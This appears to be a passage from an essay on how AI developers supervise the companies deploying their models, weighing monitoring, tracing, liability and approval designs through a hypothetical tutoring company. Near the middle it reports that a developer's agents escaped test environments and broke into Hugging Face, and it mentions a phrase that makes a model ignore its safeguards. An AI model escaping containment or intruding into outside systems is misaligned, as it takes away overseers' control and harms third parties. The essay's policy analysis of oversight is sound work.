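OpenAI let the November deadline pass. On 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep its models in the product, now called Grok Build. The deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company has published the details. If the protections include closer monitoring, OpenAI gave up cutting off access in return for seeing more of how its models are used, which is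 probably a good trade for Cursor's users. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026) reports speculation that OpenAI simply wanted the revenue before its stock market listing.

Monitoring can also serve a developer's commercial interests. In January 2026 Anthropic cut off xAI engineers after finding that they were using Claude through Cursor, according to The State of AI (2026). If that is right, Anthropic could tell where some of Cursor's users worked.

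### Insurance against one supplier

A deployer that relies on one developer is exposed to that developer's mistakes in judgement, which can be hard to appeal. Suppose the tutoring company needs six weeks to move to another model because teachers have to retest every course. If the developer ended the company's access with a week's notice, pupils would have no tutor for five weeks, in which they would normally send about 3.5 million requests.

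The company could keep a second model tested and ready for, say, $2,000 a month. If a cut-off would cost it $300,000, the second model is worth paying for when the chance of a cut-off is above 8% a year. A downloadable model is a safer backup, because nobody can switch off a copy on the company's own machines. Grok Build's terminal tool supports some downloadable models alongside Anthropic's and Google's, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

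Deployers can leave, which limits how much tracing a developer can usefully demand. Suppose 100 deployers on a developer's service break the rules, and the developer notices 30 of them. Stricter tracing raises the share it notices to 60%, but 60 of the 100 move to downloadable models, so it notices only 24 of the 40 that stay. Driving out rule-breakers may still do some good if they end up with less capable models. There is no such benefit when an honest deployer leaves to avoid handing over its pupils' conversations.

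### What the deployer's freedom costs other people

If a pupil uses the tutor to write phishing emails, strangers lose money. Suppose a check costing the tutoring company $5,000 a month would prevent $40,000 of such losses. The company has no direct commercial reason to pay for it, because none of the $40,000 is its own. Developers have a similar problem, but they also have thousands of other customers whose business could suffer if people start to see the model as a tool for fraud.

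Liability gives both companies more reason to act, though it can discourage a developer from monitoring. Aghion and Tirole describe a view in the legal literature that a principal should be liable for harm to outsiders if it had direct power to intervene and the agent can't pay. They were discussing organisations such as parent companies, and courts might treat a model developer differently. But a developer that ignored an alert would find it harder to claim it didn't know than one that never monitored. A law that requires monitoring removes some of this advantage of not monitoring.

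Developers also need to correct models already in use, and tracing can help them do this while interfering less with deployers. Suppose a researcher discovers a phrase that makes one snapshot of a model ignore its safeguards. A developer with good records can find the 400 deployers that still use the snapshot and the owners of the 90 fine-tuned models built on it, and warn them. It can also see which products let strangers type freely and deal with those first. Without such records, it may have to switch the snapshot off for everyone, including a company that uses it only to sort invoices.

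The need for correction grows as models become more capable. In its post about Cursor, OpenAI referred to a "new level of accountability" for how customers would use its next model, Astra. OpenAI had recently slowed Astra's development because its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into Hugging Face, according to Engadget.

### Who pays for the paperwork

The study by Qian and colleagues is about a different part of the trade-off, namely how regulation affects prices and quality. They model one developer and two competing companies that fine-tune its model. The developer first sets a price for fine-tuning and a price for answering requests. Each company then decides how much of its own data to train on, which determines the quality of its product. Finally, both set their prices and customers choose. The demand for the first company's product is:

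demand = 1 − *p*₁ + *q*₁ − *s* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) + *t* × (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

Here *p* is price, *q* is quality, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the two companies. A high *s* means customers readily switch to a cheaper product, and a high *t* means they readily switch to a better one.

Stronger competition on quality always leaves customers better off in this model. It also raises the developer's profits and lowers those of the two companies. Stronger competition on price helps customers only if computing or preparing data is expensive. If both are cheap, lower prices make the companies cut back on training data so much that the loss of quality outweighs the savings. Public subsidies for computing are worth their cost only in the opposite case, when these costs are low. (Parts of the paper's discussion reverse these conditions, but its abstract and formal results agree.)

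The model contains no monitoring, misuse or harm to outsiders, and its developer doesn't compete with its customers. It therefore can't tell a regulator how much tracing to require, but it can help show who would pay for it. Suppose a new rule makes companies document the origin of every training example, so that data becomes more expensive to prepare. For a company with no rival, and with the developer's prices fixed, the model's formula simplifies to:

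amount of training data = constant ÷ (4*c* − 1)

Here *c* measures the cost of preparing data. If the rule raises *c* from 1 to 1.5, the company trains on 40% less data and its customers get a worse product. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is plausible, which is a reason to keep lineage records cheap.

A rule that made tutoring companies publish their error rates would probably strengthen competition on quality. In this model, pupils and the developer would then gain, while the tutoring companies' profits would fall. Deployers may therefore resist disclosure even when it helps their own customers.

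### Four designs for the tutoring company

Suppose the tutoring company could choose among four ways for the developer to supervise it. Under approval before launch, the developer reviews every major feature, as OpenAI once reviewed every application. Under monitoring after launch, the company launches when it likes and the developer checks the traffic. Under tiered access, the company faces fewer restrictions if it proves more about itself. Under delegated monitoring, the company or an outside auditor checks the traffic and reports to the developer.

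| Design | Delay | Data exposed to the developer | Discretion kept | Violations likely to be noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Days or weeks for each major feature | Product plans, but no pupils' questions | Least, because the developer can veto features | Dangerous designs, but hardly any misuse by pupils |
| Monitoring after launch | None | Questions and answers, often for about 30 days | Broad, until the developer objects | Misuse that is visible in the text |
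| Tiered access | One long check at the start | Company and staff documents, usually traffic too | Broad within the approved purpose | Unsuitable customers; later misuse only if someone also monitors |
| Delegated monitoring | Time to set up the checks | Totals and reported cases | Broadest | Possibly the most, but the developer depends on honest reports |

Approval suits products that change slowly and could do harm that is hard to undo, such as a tool that marks final exams or a talking toy for small children. It is a poor fit for the everyday tutor, which changes often. If the company makes 100 changes a year and each review takes three days, the reviews add up to 300 days. Pressure to hurry would also weaken the reviews, since Aghion and Tirole find that a superior is more likely to approve a proposal without much checking when the decision is urgent.

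Monitoring after launch resembles contingent delegation, in which the agent starts without permission and the principal can stop the project later, but only at a cost. She steps in only when the problem is worse than the cost of stopping. If stopping costs her $50,000, she tolerates a $10,000 problem but stops the project over a $200,000 one. The agent keeps more initiative than under prior approval, and the principal keeps more control than if she couldn't intervene at all.

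In the model, the principal bears the cost of stopping, but a developer that cuts off the tutor loses only one customer's fees, while 200,000 pupils lose their lessons. The developer may therefore intervene too readily. Having to pay compensation for mistaken suspensions would make it more careful. With that change, monitoring after launch seems the best fit for homework help, because most misuse shows in the text and the company can usually correct a bad answer. The two checks described earlier would let the developer notice about 24 of the 30 seriously harmful requests each month.

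Tiered access suits specialist work, such as a laboratory's research on viruses, but it does little for a tutoring company, because a check on the company doesn't cover the pupils who use its service.

Delegated monitoring is most useful for confidential conversations. Suppose schools ask the company for a counselling chat where pupils can talk about trouble at home. The company knows each pupil's age and earlier messages, so it might catch 27 of 30 harmful requests. But if it reports only two-thirds of those, the developer learns of 18, fewer than it would have found on its own.

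An independent auditor, chosen jointly by the developer and the company, could help with this. Aghion and Tirole suggest that owners sometimes leave hard decisions to managers whose interests lie between the owners' and the workers', which reassures the workers while letting the owners keep some control. The auditor might play a similar part. It would need the power to act, for example to suspend one pupil's access. The developer could test the auditor by planting a few harmful conversations and counting how many it reports.

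The company could combine several of these designs, using monitoring for homework help, prior approval for the exam marker and an auditor for the counselling chat. None of them would protect it from a developer that wanted to sell its own tutor, so the company would also need a contract that keeps its logs away from the developer's product staff and guarantees several weeks' notice of any non-emergency cut-off.
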